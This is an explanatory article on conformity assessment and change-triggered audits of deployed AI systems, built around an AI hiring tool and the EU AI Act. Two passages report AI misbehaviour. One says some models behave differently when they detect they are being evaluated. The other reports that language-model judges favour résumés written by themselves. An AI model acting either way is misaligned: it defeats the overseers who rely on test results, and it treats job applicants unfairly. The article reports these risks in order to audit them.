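# Conformity assessment and change-triggered audits of deployed AI systems

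## What is assessed, by whom, and why one assessment is not enough

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets its stated requirements. Makers of machinery, toys and medical devices do it before they sell their products, and European law extends the practice to some AI systems, including tools that employers use to choose staff. It works best when the product stays the same, but AI systems often change. A supplier may replace the model, someone may edit the instructions, or people may start using the system differently. The test results from before release then no longer fully describe the system in use. One remedy is to combine three examinations: a design review before anyone builds the system, a conformity assessment before it goes into use, and operational audits of the running system when something important changes.

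### Three examinations and their blind spots

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements may come from a law, a standard or a technical specification, and the object assessed may be a product, a service, a person or a design. The assessment may find that the requirements are not met. It covers only the stated requirements, so a hiring tool that treats older applicants badly can still pass if the requirements cover accuracy but not age.

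A design review takes place while the system is still a plan. Reviewers examine its intended purpose, limits, controls and fallback, which is whatever takes over if the operator has to switch the system off. Changes are easiest to make at this stage, but there is no behaviour to observe yet. For example, a reviewer can check that recruiters will be able to overrule a ranking, but not whether they will do so. Since ISO/IEC count designs among the possible objects of conformity assessment, a design review against written requirements is strictly speaking an early conformity assessment. The separate name is still useful because the evidence is so different from that available in later assessments.

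The conformity assessment proper takes place once the system exists, so the assessor can run the exact configuration that the provider means to ship (model version, prompts, tools, memory, data sources, filters and settings) and measure it against each requirement. The configuration and its measured behaviour form the baseline for judging later change. However, the assessor cannot observe how the system will be used next year. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why results from before release may not hold afterwards. Controlled tests leave out most of the variety of real interactions. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

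An operational audit examines a system in use, with evidence from its operation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the term only for audits of data pipelines, logging and uptime, but the wider sense used here also covers outcomes. The auditor sees real inputs and real staff, but only after the system has affected people. The auditor also often lacks correct answers to check the system's outputs against. Rao and colleagues cite research in which the true labels for live cases arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. This problem is especially bad in hiring, because an employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

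An audit's requirements also need to be set before it starts. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in false alarm rates and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. They could rely on the same data and still disagree because they were checking different requirements.

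### The parties, and a running example

A software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a large employer uses it on 40,000 applications a month. The tool runs on a language model that the company rents from a vendor. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write it. A failure is a qualified applicant whom the tool ranks below the shortlist cut-off. The agreed limit on failures is 2% of all applications, or 800 a month. The true rate at launch is 1%, or 400 a month. One group makes up 5% of applicants, or 2,000 a month. Recruiters recheck 100 randomly chosen cases a week. None of the parties can observe the true rate directly, so they have to estimate it from samples.

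*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines terms for most of the parties (European Commission). The software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The model vendor is also a provider, of a general-purpose AI model, and the software company that builds on that model is a "downstream provider". A market surveillance authority in each country acts as regulator. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated under the Act.

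No one in this chain sees the whole system. The vendor knows when the model changes but not how the change affects job applications. The software company knows its own prompts, and only the employer can see what recruiters do with the list. Rao and colleagues report the same complaint from practitioners, one of whom called it "information asymmetry in monitoring". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The amendment also adds this duty to those that carry fines. How much the agreement helps will depend on its wording, since a promise of documentation would help the software company less than a promise of notice before the vendor replaces the model.

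### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the object. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object checks it, as when the software company tests its own tool. A second party has a user's interest in the object. For example, the employer might run its own trial before signing the contract. The standard also lists regulators that protect consumers as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party assessment.

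After an assessment, a first party issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification. The standard vocabulary has no term for a second party's statement. For hiring tools, the EU accepts a declaration. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of employment systems follow an internal procedure with no notified body, under rules that will apply from December 2027.

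A third party has less reason than the provider to overlook a bad result, though perhaps the difference is smaller than the label suggests. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A fee need not give the provider control over the assessor, but it does give the assessor a reason to keep the provider happy.

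Outside assessors also tend to have less access. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams have "white-box" access to the model's internals and training data, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. For the ranking tool, even the provider's own team lacks white-box access, because the model belongs to the vendor.

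The US telecommunications agency NTIA proposed in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations and about the controls that govern it. Some public comments to the agency warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. That risk exists whoever does the assessing. Even an honest third party will tell the employer very little if it certifies the ranking tool against an undemanding definition of failure.

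### What shapes behaviour in use

A test score measures a model under test conditions, but applicants encounter the system's effective behaviour, meaning what the whole arrangement does in real use. At least nine things shape that behaviour.

| What shapes behaviour | In the ranking tool, for example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model | Vendor |
| Prompts | Standing instructions on how to score an application | Software company |
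| Tools | A program that extracts text from uploaded files | Software company |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier recruiter feedback | The system, as it runs |
| Retrieved data | Job descriptions and lists of accepted qualifications | Employer |
| Filters | A rule that sets aside incomplete applications | Software company or employer |
| Users | Applicants, whose text the tool reads | Applicants |
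| Staff who act on the output | Recruiters | Employer |
| Connected systems | A job board that forwards applications | The job board's owner |

The first six are part of the configuration, which a provider can at least try to record. The other three are outside it, and changes to them don't change any version number.

Applicants' writing tools are a good example. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was common, had several language models write their own versions of each, and then used the same models as judges. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally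 qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés.

The study compares résumés at a single moment, but its results imply that an unaided applicant's chances fall as more applicants use the favoured model. Suppose the shortlist has a fixed number of places and the favoured résumés have a 40% advantage. If a share *s* of applicants use the favoured model, an unaided applicant's chance of a place is proportional to 1/(1 + 0.4*s*). When *s* rises from 10% to 60%, that chance falls by about 16%, even though the code, prompts and model are unchanged. The models in the study are now old, and the size of the effect may well differ for current ones. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the résumé, or having it vote alongside smaller models, cut the preference by between 17% and 63%. An assessor who tested the tool only on résumés from before the rise in use would have had no reason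 to try either.

Recruiters affect how fair the results are as much as applicants do. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists made by recruiters, by an AI tool and by both together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the tool's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who worked through the tool's recommendations and then searched for more candidates by hand. An employer that drops the manual search to save time may therefore get a less fair result from the same tool.

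### Which changes matter

At least one of the system's nine parts is always changing, and nobody can reassess the system every time an applicant buys new software. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, since no set of accounts is free of error. They rely on the concept of materiality, which treats information as material if it could change the decision of someone relying on it. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, calls a matter material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it ...".

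In the bulletin, the SEC's staff accept the rule of thumb that errors under 5% are immaterial, but only as a first step in the analysis. A company's managers and auditor can't dismiss errors that together overstate income by 4% on that basis alone. A small error can matter a great deal if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a trend or affects compliance with a regulation.

In AI assessment, materiality applies to changes in the system rather than errors in a report. A change is material if the last assessment no longer holds for at least one requirement, and learning this could reasonably lead someone who relies on the assessment to make a different decision. The kind of change matters as well as its size. If the ranking tool began to weigh applicants' dates of birth, the change would be material even if the failure rate stayed at 1%. Legal tests such as the EU's "substantial modification"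 are narrower and have their own wording.

Small changes also add up. Four prompt edits that each add 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate look harmless individually, but together they raise it from 1% to 2.2%. Financial auditors guard against this kind of accumulation by working to a stricter threshold than the official one. *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British audit regulator FRC's standard on materiality, calls this stricter threshold "performance materiality" and has auditors set it low enough to leave room for errors they haven't found. It also requires them to revise the threshold if they learn something that would have led them to choose a different one at the start. For the ranking tool, the equivalent is to start investigating well before the estimated failure rate reaches 2%.

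Under the FRC standard for accounting materiality, auditors consider the needs of a report's users as a group and disregard the effect on particular individuals. That is reasonable for investors, who chose to rely on the accounts, but it transfers badly to applicants. They didn't choose the tool and will probably never see its assessment, yet they suffer most of the harm when it fails. The employer's decision may be the one that matters, but it has to take that harm into account.

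Accountants do have ways to catch errors that a total can hide. The FRC standard calls for lower thresholds for particular classes of items where smaller errors could influence a reader, and the SEC bulletin does not let an overstatement in one place cancel an error in another. The group that makes up 5% of applicants needs the same protection. If everyone else's failure rate stays at 1%, the group's rate can rise to 21% before the overall rate reaches the 2% limit (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%). At 21%, 420 qualified people in the group would miss the shortlist each month, compared with 20 if the group had started at the overall rate. The weekly recheck would be slow to establish the group's failure rate, because only about five of its 100 random cases come from the group. At a 1% rate, the recruiters would expect to find one failure there every 20 weeks.

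## Reviewing the design before the system is built

The software company and the employer should decide on the 2% limit, the definition of a failure and the weekly recheck of 100 cases before anyone builds the ranking tool. They can do so in the design review, which mainly produces documents for later assessors. In these documents, the reviewers record what the tool is for, how it could do harm, how they will measure the harm and what would stop the project.

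### The steps and the documents they leave

| Step | Document | Who uses it later |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the intended purpose and excluded uses | Purpose statement | Conformity assessor, to choose test cases; auditor, to spot uses that nobody assessed |
| Draw the system boundary | Diagram and list of parts, with owners | Conformity assessor, to record the baseline |
| List hazards | Hazard log | Conformity assessor, to check the controls; auditor, to add incidents |
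| Turn requirements into metrics | Table of metrics and thresholds | Conformity assessor and auditor, who apply the same definitions |
| Choose human oversight and fallback | Oversight and fallback plan | Auditor, to compare the plan with what staff do |
| Decide what to log | Log specification | Auditor, to reconstruct decisions |
| Settle who may change what | Table of change rights; vendor contract | Auditor, to trace a change to the person who approved it |
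| Set the conditions for going ahead | Signed decision record | Conformity assessor; regulator, if something goes wrong |

A provider that carries out its own conformity assessment of a hiring tool has to verify that the design and development process matches the technical documentation, according to *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. If the provider kept no record of that process, it would have to rely on memory.

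The purpose statement has to be narrow enough to test. "Supports recruitment" is too loose because it doesn't specify which jobs, languages or file formats an assessor should try. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the EU AI Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for this kind of tool. The questions cover, for example, which languages the system supports and which features of a candidate the developers assume will predict job performance. The toolkit still needs trials with real users, but it is a good source of questions. Reviewers should also list excluded uses, since an employer that owns a ranking tool may be tempted to use it for promotions or redundancies.

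The boundary should include the people who act on the output as well as the software. For each thing left outside it, such as the job board that forwards applications, the reviewers write down their assumptions, for instance that the board passes on files unaltered.

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a standard order, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends to AI developers. The engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and a named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Suppose the hazard is that the tool marks down older applicants. The company can remove dates of birth before the model reads an application, but graduation years still reveal age. It can remove those too, but someone still has to decide whether the risk from the remaining clues,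 such as a 30-year work history, is acceptable.

Turning a requirement into a metric is harder than it looks. Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a medical device that must be "portable". The designers first specify a weight of 3 lb plus or minus 1 kg, which allows anything from about 0.8 to 5.2 lb. They then notice the mixed units and change the tolerance to 1 lb, which allows 2 to 4 lb. A later review finds that lifeguards and coastguards will carry the device along with other equipment, so the team adds a requirement that it fit into a standard emergency bag.

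The loose requirement for the ranking tool is that it should not overlook qualified applicants. The reviewers have to decide who judges whether an applicant is qualified (perhaps two recruiters who haven't seen the ranking), which mix of jobs and what period to cover, and what total to measure the overlooked applicants against. The choice of total changes what the limit means. The agreed limit of 2% of all applications allows the tool to overlook 800 qualified people a month. If a quarter of the 40,000 applicants are qualified, that is 8% of the people the tool should have found. If only a tenth are qualified, it is 20%, which an employer that agreed to 2% might not accept.

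Plans for oversight and fallback also need numbers. Recruiters who search below the cut-off by hand can produce fairer lists, but only if the employer gives them time. If the fallback is for people to read every application, at three minutes each, this takes 2,000 hours a month, or 12 to 13 full-time recruiters. An employer that has cut its team to four since buying the tool could not do this.

### What is cheap now and costly later

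A year after launch, the company can still rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but it can't recover evidence that nobody collected or bargaining power that it gave up when it signed a contract. The omissions that do the most damage later therefore tend to involve logs and change rights.

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs the application as it arrived, the text the extraction program took from it, the job description, the prompt and model versions, the settings, the score and rank, and what the recruiter then did. Adding these fields to a design takes little work, but if the company adds them six months after launch, 240,000 applications will already have gone through without them. The logs will contain personal data, so the reviewers also have to decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

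Version pinning means asking the vendor for one exact version of the model instead of whichever is newest. Where the vendor offers it, pinning may take a single setting. Without it, the company may not know which model produced its baseline and may have to repeat the assessment. Vendors retire old versions, so pinning only postpones a change, but the company has a date to prepare for.

Rollback is the ability to return to an earlier configuration. The company needs to keep its old prompts and settings and a copy of the tool's memory from before each change. If a new version rewrites the only store of recruiter feedback, the old version may no longer work. Rollback also depends on the vendor, because an earlier version of the tool can't run once the vendor has switched off the model behind it.

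*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors may also update a model without notice. The owner of a system therefore can't assume that the assessed configuration will stay fixed. The remedy is a contractual right to notice, which the company is most likely to get if it negotiates before signing. The notice period should be longer than a retest. If a retest takes six weeks, 30 days' notice leaves nearly two weeks in which the company must either switch the tool off or run it on a model it hasn't finished assessing.

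The vendor may refuse. Punzi and colleagues observe that model vendors hold most of the bargaining power, and that the AI Act entitles companies that build on a model to only part of the documentation that regulators can get. The Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, but the office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. If the vendor refuses, the reviewers can look for another vendor or have the company run a downloadable model on its own servers. They can also accept the risk and have the company run the same test applications every day to catch a change.

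### Who can stop the project

The last step is to set the conditions for going ahead and to name someone with the authority to refuse, since a review without that authority is only advisory. Medical device makers and nuclear regulators have long dealt with this problem and have divided the authority in different ways.

The FDA's design controls took effect in 1997, and the current version of the rule, in force since 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485. Tartal describes the stages:

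- *Planning and inputs.* The manufacturer plans the work, starting with risk, and records requirements that are complete, unambiguous, testable and free of conflicts.
- *Outputs and review.* Designers produce the specifications, the device and its acceptance criteria. A suitable team reviews them at set stages and records what has to be done.
- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks the outputs against the inputs ("I made the device correctly"). Validation checks that the device suits its intended use ("I made the correct device").
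- *Transfer and changes.* The manufacturer confirms that it can produce the design reliably. After that, it must review, test and approve each design change before making it, and keep the records in a design file.

The manufacturer makes most of the decisions and has to start design controls before a clinical study or an application to the FDA. The agency can inspect the records, and it switched to a new inspection process on the day the rule took effect, according to its web page *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

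Tartal cites an FDA finding that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The FDA made that judgement after the recalls, without comparing manufacturers that had such controls with those that didn't. Design problems were still among the most frequent causes of recalls from 2003 to 2012, well after the design control rule took effect. These figures can't show whether there would have been more of them without the rule.

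Britain gives an outside regulator a larger role. In a Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design separately from any application to build it on a particular site. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets out three steps. In the first, which takes about a year, the designer and the regulators agree the scope and look for gaps. The second also takes about a year and is a search for "showstoppers". In the third, which takes about two years, assessors examine samples of the safety and security case in detail. Before each new step, both sides check that they are ready, and ONR can refuse to proceed.

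At the end of the assessment, ONR can confirm that the design is acceptable, give an interim confirmation that lists unresolved issues, or refuse. A designer that agrees a narrower scope gets a statement instead, as Holtec did for its SMR-300 reactor in March 2026 (ONR's *Active assessments* has the current list). The process is voluntary, and none of these outcomes is legally binding. ONR's binding powers apply later, under the site licence. *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* explains that the regulator can set hold points, such as the start of safety-related construction, which the company may not pass without ONR's permission.

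The process is slow. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) reports that the assessment of one design, the UK HPR1000, ran from 2017 to 2022. The regulators now want to finish in two years, excluding the first step, according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). To meet that target, they are demanding a more stable design and fuller documents at the start. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government told the regulators to begin work on another reactor, the Xe-100.

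AI developers can copy much of this. ONR has the designer freeze the design documents on a set date, and the safety case must match them exactly. Later changes go through a process that sorts them by their effect on safety and security. The configuration list and the table of change rights can fix the ranking tool's design and control later changes in the same way.

ONR also separates what it can settle for any site from what depends on the operator. It records the more significant open matters as findings that the future operator must resolve. The software company can't know how the employer's recruiters will use the ranking, so it can similarly give the employer a written list of open questions, with a deadline for answering each.

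Other parts transfer badly to AI systems. ONR's conclusions last for ten years unless new information undermines them, while a model vendor may replace its product within months. Lee and colleagues add that traditional safety arguments rely on the same input always producing the same output, which a language model doesn't guarantee. In the EU, there is also no outside regulator that must approve a hiring tool before launch. The employer can create its own hold point through a contract that rules out live applications and payment until the software company has met the conditions.

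### The objection that nobody knows what a model will do

Reactor designers know most of the relevant physics before they start, whereas developers of a new language model know much less about what it will be able to do. Lee and colleagues write that the capabilities of such systems are "discovered after training rather than defined before it". A review held before training may therefore look like guesswork.

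The objection is weaker for the ranking tool than for the model underneath it. The software company is renting an existing model, so it can try the model on a few hundred old applications before committing to a design. Tartal similarly advises device makers to start design controls once a feasibility test has succeeded. But the company can't test the vendor's next model this way, and the objection applies fully to a vendor about to train one.

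Reviewers can decide in advance what the system must not do, which tests it will face and what will follow from each result, without predicting the results. Medical researchers set the stopping rules of a drug trial beforehand because they don't know how the trial will turn out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule for AI developers. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. If the developer can't achieve that, it pauses development or deployment.

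ONR deals with a milder form of the same problem. It accepts that much of the evidence for a reactor's safety won't exist until suppliers have made and tested the equipment. At the design stage, it asks how the designer will make sure that the finished plant meets the claims made for it.

Several authors want AI developers to start their safety cases early. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Feakins and colleagues object that most work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on the moment of deployment, when the developer tests a finished model and argues from the absence of bad results. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers use their risk assessment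 at design time to set out the claims they will need to make and the evidence each will require, then add results as they arrive. Both papers explain how to build such a case, but neither measures whether starting early prevents harm.

Some proposals would require a safety case before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could require developers to show that a large training run is acceptably safe, and might eventually have to approve it in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that technical teams make a safety case to the project's board before they pass each of a list of thresholds. It also concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. If so, a board that insisted on them would have to forbid some training runs, which may be what some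 supporters want. A less demanding board could ask for the hazards, tests, thresholds and stopping conditions before training, and for the full case before deployment.

Companies had made little progress on this by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria and found a median of 18% and a top score of 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they tended to promise future safeguards without specifying them. The scores cover only what the companies had written down, so actual practice may have been better or worse.

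Fixing the tests in advance doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has thought of. A team that reviewed a ranking tool in 2021 would probably not have listed a preference for AI-written résumés as a hazard. Reviewers can set aside time for open-ended testing and let auditors add to the hazard log. This makes auditors more likely to find unlisted hazards but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### A one-page record for the ranking tool

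The software company and the employer might fill in their record like this. The numbers that go beyond the running example are illustrative.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank applications in English for office jobs; recruiters decide whom to interview |
| Excluded uses | Automatic rejection, promotion, redundancy |
| Boundary | Model, prompts, tools, memory, retrieved data, filters and recruiters inside; job board and applicants' writing software outside, with a monthly check |
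| Main hazards | Tool misses qualified people; one group fares worse; extraction garbles a file; model favours AI-written text; recruiters stop looking below the cut-off |
| Overall limit | Failures in at most 2% of all applications (800 a month); investigation starts at 1.5% (600) |
| Limit for the group that makes up 5% of applicants | Failures in at most 2% of its applications (40 a month) |
| Checks | 100 random cases a week, plus an extra sample from the group |
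| Oversight | Recruiters search below the cut-off for every vacancy and can overrule any ranking |
| Fallback | Last assessed version within one day; if that fails, recruiters read applications for urgent vacancies and the employer delays the rest |
| Logs | All the fields needed to reconstruct a decision, kept for 12 months |
| Changes | Software company may change prompts and tools after a retest; employer may edit job descriptions; vendor gives 60 days' notice of a new model |
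| Conditions for going ahead | Both limits met in the conformity assessment; a trial reconstruction from the logs succeeds; vendor has signed the notice clause |
| Authority to refuse | Employer's head of recruitment |
| Open question for the employer | Do recruiters still search below the cut-off in busy weeks? Answer due three months after launch |

The separate limit for the group catches a rise that the overall rate would hide, but the reviewers still have to check that the planned samples are large enough to detect a breach. The head of recruitment, rather than the software company, has the authority to refuse the launch because the company has a financial reason to go ahead. The head of recruitment may also be under pressure to cut costs, so a larger employer might give this authority to someone outside the recruitment department.

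### How a weak review shows later

A threshold set after testing is a warning sign. Suppose the finished tool misses 1,000 qualified applicants a month, or 2.5% of applications. It would fail a written limit of 2%, but if nobody wrote down a limit, the company can report that the tool avoids this error in 97.5% of cases and call that a pass. An auditor can check for this by comparing the date on the table of metrics with the date of the first test. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it should record them and keep the result under the old threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a revision was justified.

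Poor logs become obvious when an auditor tries to find out why the tool ranked a particular applicant below the cut-off three months ago. A second run may give a different score even if the logs are complete, but the logs should at least show what text the model received, which version of the model scored it and what the score was. If the log contains only the final rank, the auditor can't tell whether the model scored a good application too low or the extraction program gave it half a page of garbled text.

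An untested fallback may go unnoticed until the employer needs it, and a vague purpose statement can go unnoticed for longer. If the statement reads "support for staffing decisions", the employer can use the tool to choose people for redundancy, and an auditor who checks that use against the statement will find nothing wrong.

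## Assessing conformity before deployment

Once the ranking tool is built, someone has to show that it meets its requirements. The EU AI Act contains the fullest legal scheme for this. It requires a conformity assessment for every high-risk system, a category that covers AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, and the Act requires no outside review.

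The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of them sets a maximum failure rate. The software company and the employer chose the 2% limit for the ranking tool, and no figure in the Act prevented them from choosing 3%.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 assigns each kind of high-risk system to a procedure. The table is based on the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

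| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses internal control (Annex VI) or a notified body (Annex VII) | Optional |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Required |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | Annex VI | None |
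| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment and similar products | The product law's own procedure, plus checks from the AI Act | Depends on the product law |
| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products | Outside Article 43; left to the product laws | Depends on the product law |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested. Once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Common specifications are the Commission's own substitute for standards that are late or inadequate.

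The ranking tool belongs in the third row, because the Act's list of employment uses includes filtering job applications. Jacobs and colleagues describe an exemption for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only converted applications into a common format might qualify. The ranking tool would not, because it determines which applicants recruiters see first.

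The Commission may move any of the uses in the third row to the notified-body procedure without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed the requirements through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The requirements for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and on member states being slow to set up their authorities.

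The postponement covers the parts of the Act that classify systems, set the requirements and list the provider's duties. Article 43 is in a different part and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. This makes little practical difference, because a provider has no binding requirements to assess a system against until the postponed parts apply.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the amending regulation, one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software company sold its first copy of the ranking tool in November 2027, it could therefore go on selling the same design to new employers without an assessment. This gives companies a reason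 to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI is short. The provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. A quality management system is the set of written procedures by which a company controls design, testing, changes and complaints.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets each requirement.
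3. It verifies that the development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after launch, match the documentation.

The provider submits nothing for approval. The requirement to test the system comes from the rules on technical documentation, not from Annex VI. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's purpose and version, the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, and the foreseeable ways the system could do harm. The documentation must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

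If the provider is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, names the signatory and any standards used, and states that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The provider keeps the declaration for ten years. It also adds the CE marking used on products sold in Europe (a digital one for software) and registers the system in an EU database. The entry for a hiring tool includes the declaration and the instructions for use, which a rejected applicant could look up, but not the test reports that support the declaration.

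Internal control produces no certificate and has no expiry date. The provider must keep the declaration up to date, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that the provider checks its quality system and monitoring plan only once, and nobody checks whether it follows them. They write in a personal capacity but work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets outside assessors, so they may be more inclined than most to see a need for such assessors. Their objection is still strong for the ranking tool, whose provider may edit the prompts many times after signing the declaration.

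### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, an outside assessor examines both the company and the system:

1. *Application.* The provider submits its quality management documents and the technical documentation for each system. It applies separately for an assessment of the particular system. Both applications include a written declaration that it has not applied to another notified body as well.
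2. *Quality system.* The notified body decides whether the quality system meets Article 17 and gives reasons.
3. *Documents and data.* The body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection.
4. *Tests.* The body can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
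5. *The model.* The body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only as a last resort. It must first exhaust all other reasonable means and then make a reasoned request.
6. *Decision.* The body issues a certificate, possibly with conditions, or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
7. *Surveillance.* The body carries out periodic audits of the quality system, may test the system again, and decides whether a planned change needs a new assessment.

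A certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product. The assessor can renew it after a reassessment and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. The provider signs the declaration of conformity, so it remains responsible even if the assessor missed something.

A notified body may find it hard to get access to the model in a system like the ranking tool, because the model belongs to the vendor. The body would depend on the technical access that the software company had secured in its written agreement.

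### AI inside regulated products

A manufacturer that puts AI into a lift or a medical device follows the existing assessment procedure for that product, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that they vary widely. In some, an assessor examines a specimen of the product, while others focus on the manufacturer's quality system.

They argue that a single inspection of the product can't settle whether a system that learns or behaves unpredictably will keep meeting its requirements, so the assessor also has to examine how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour. But an assessor who examined only the organisation might never test the system. The Act originally allowed assessors to skip examining the organisation, and the Commission's proposed amendment would have allowed them to skip testing the system. The final text of Article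 43 closed both gaps by requiring an assessment of the quality system, followed by surveillance, as well as checks of the technical documentation.

Jacobs and colleagues also criticize the AI Act for treating AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Legislators mostly wrote those product laws without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software whose errors could kill a patient. EU device law puts it in the highest risk class but exempts it from third-party assessment because it is custom-made. The AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to it. The criticism still stands because the 2026 amendment didn't change the third-party assessment condition.

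The amendment moved machinery entirely out of this scheme and into the group of products governed by their own laws. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Under Annex VII, the provider can choose any notified body and pays for its work. An assessor known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. The usual example of what can go wrong is the scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

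The French breast implant maker PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence of a problem.

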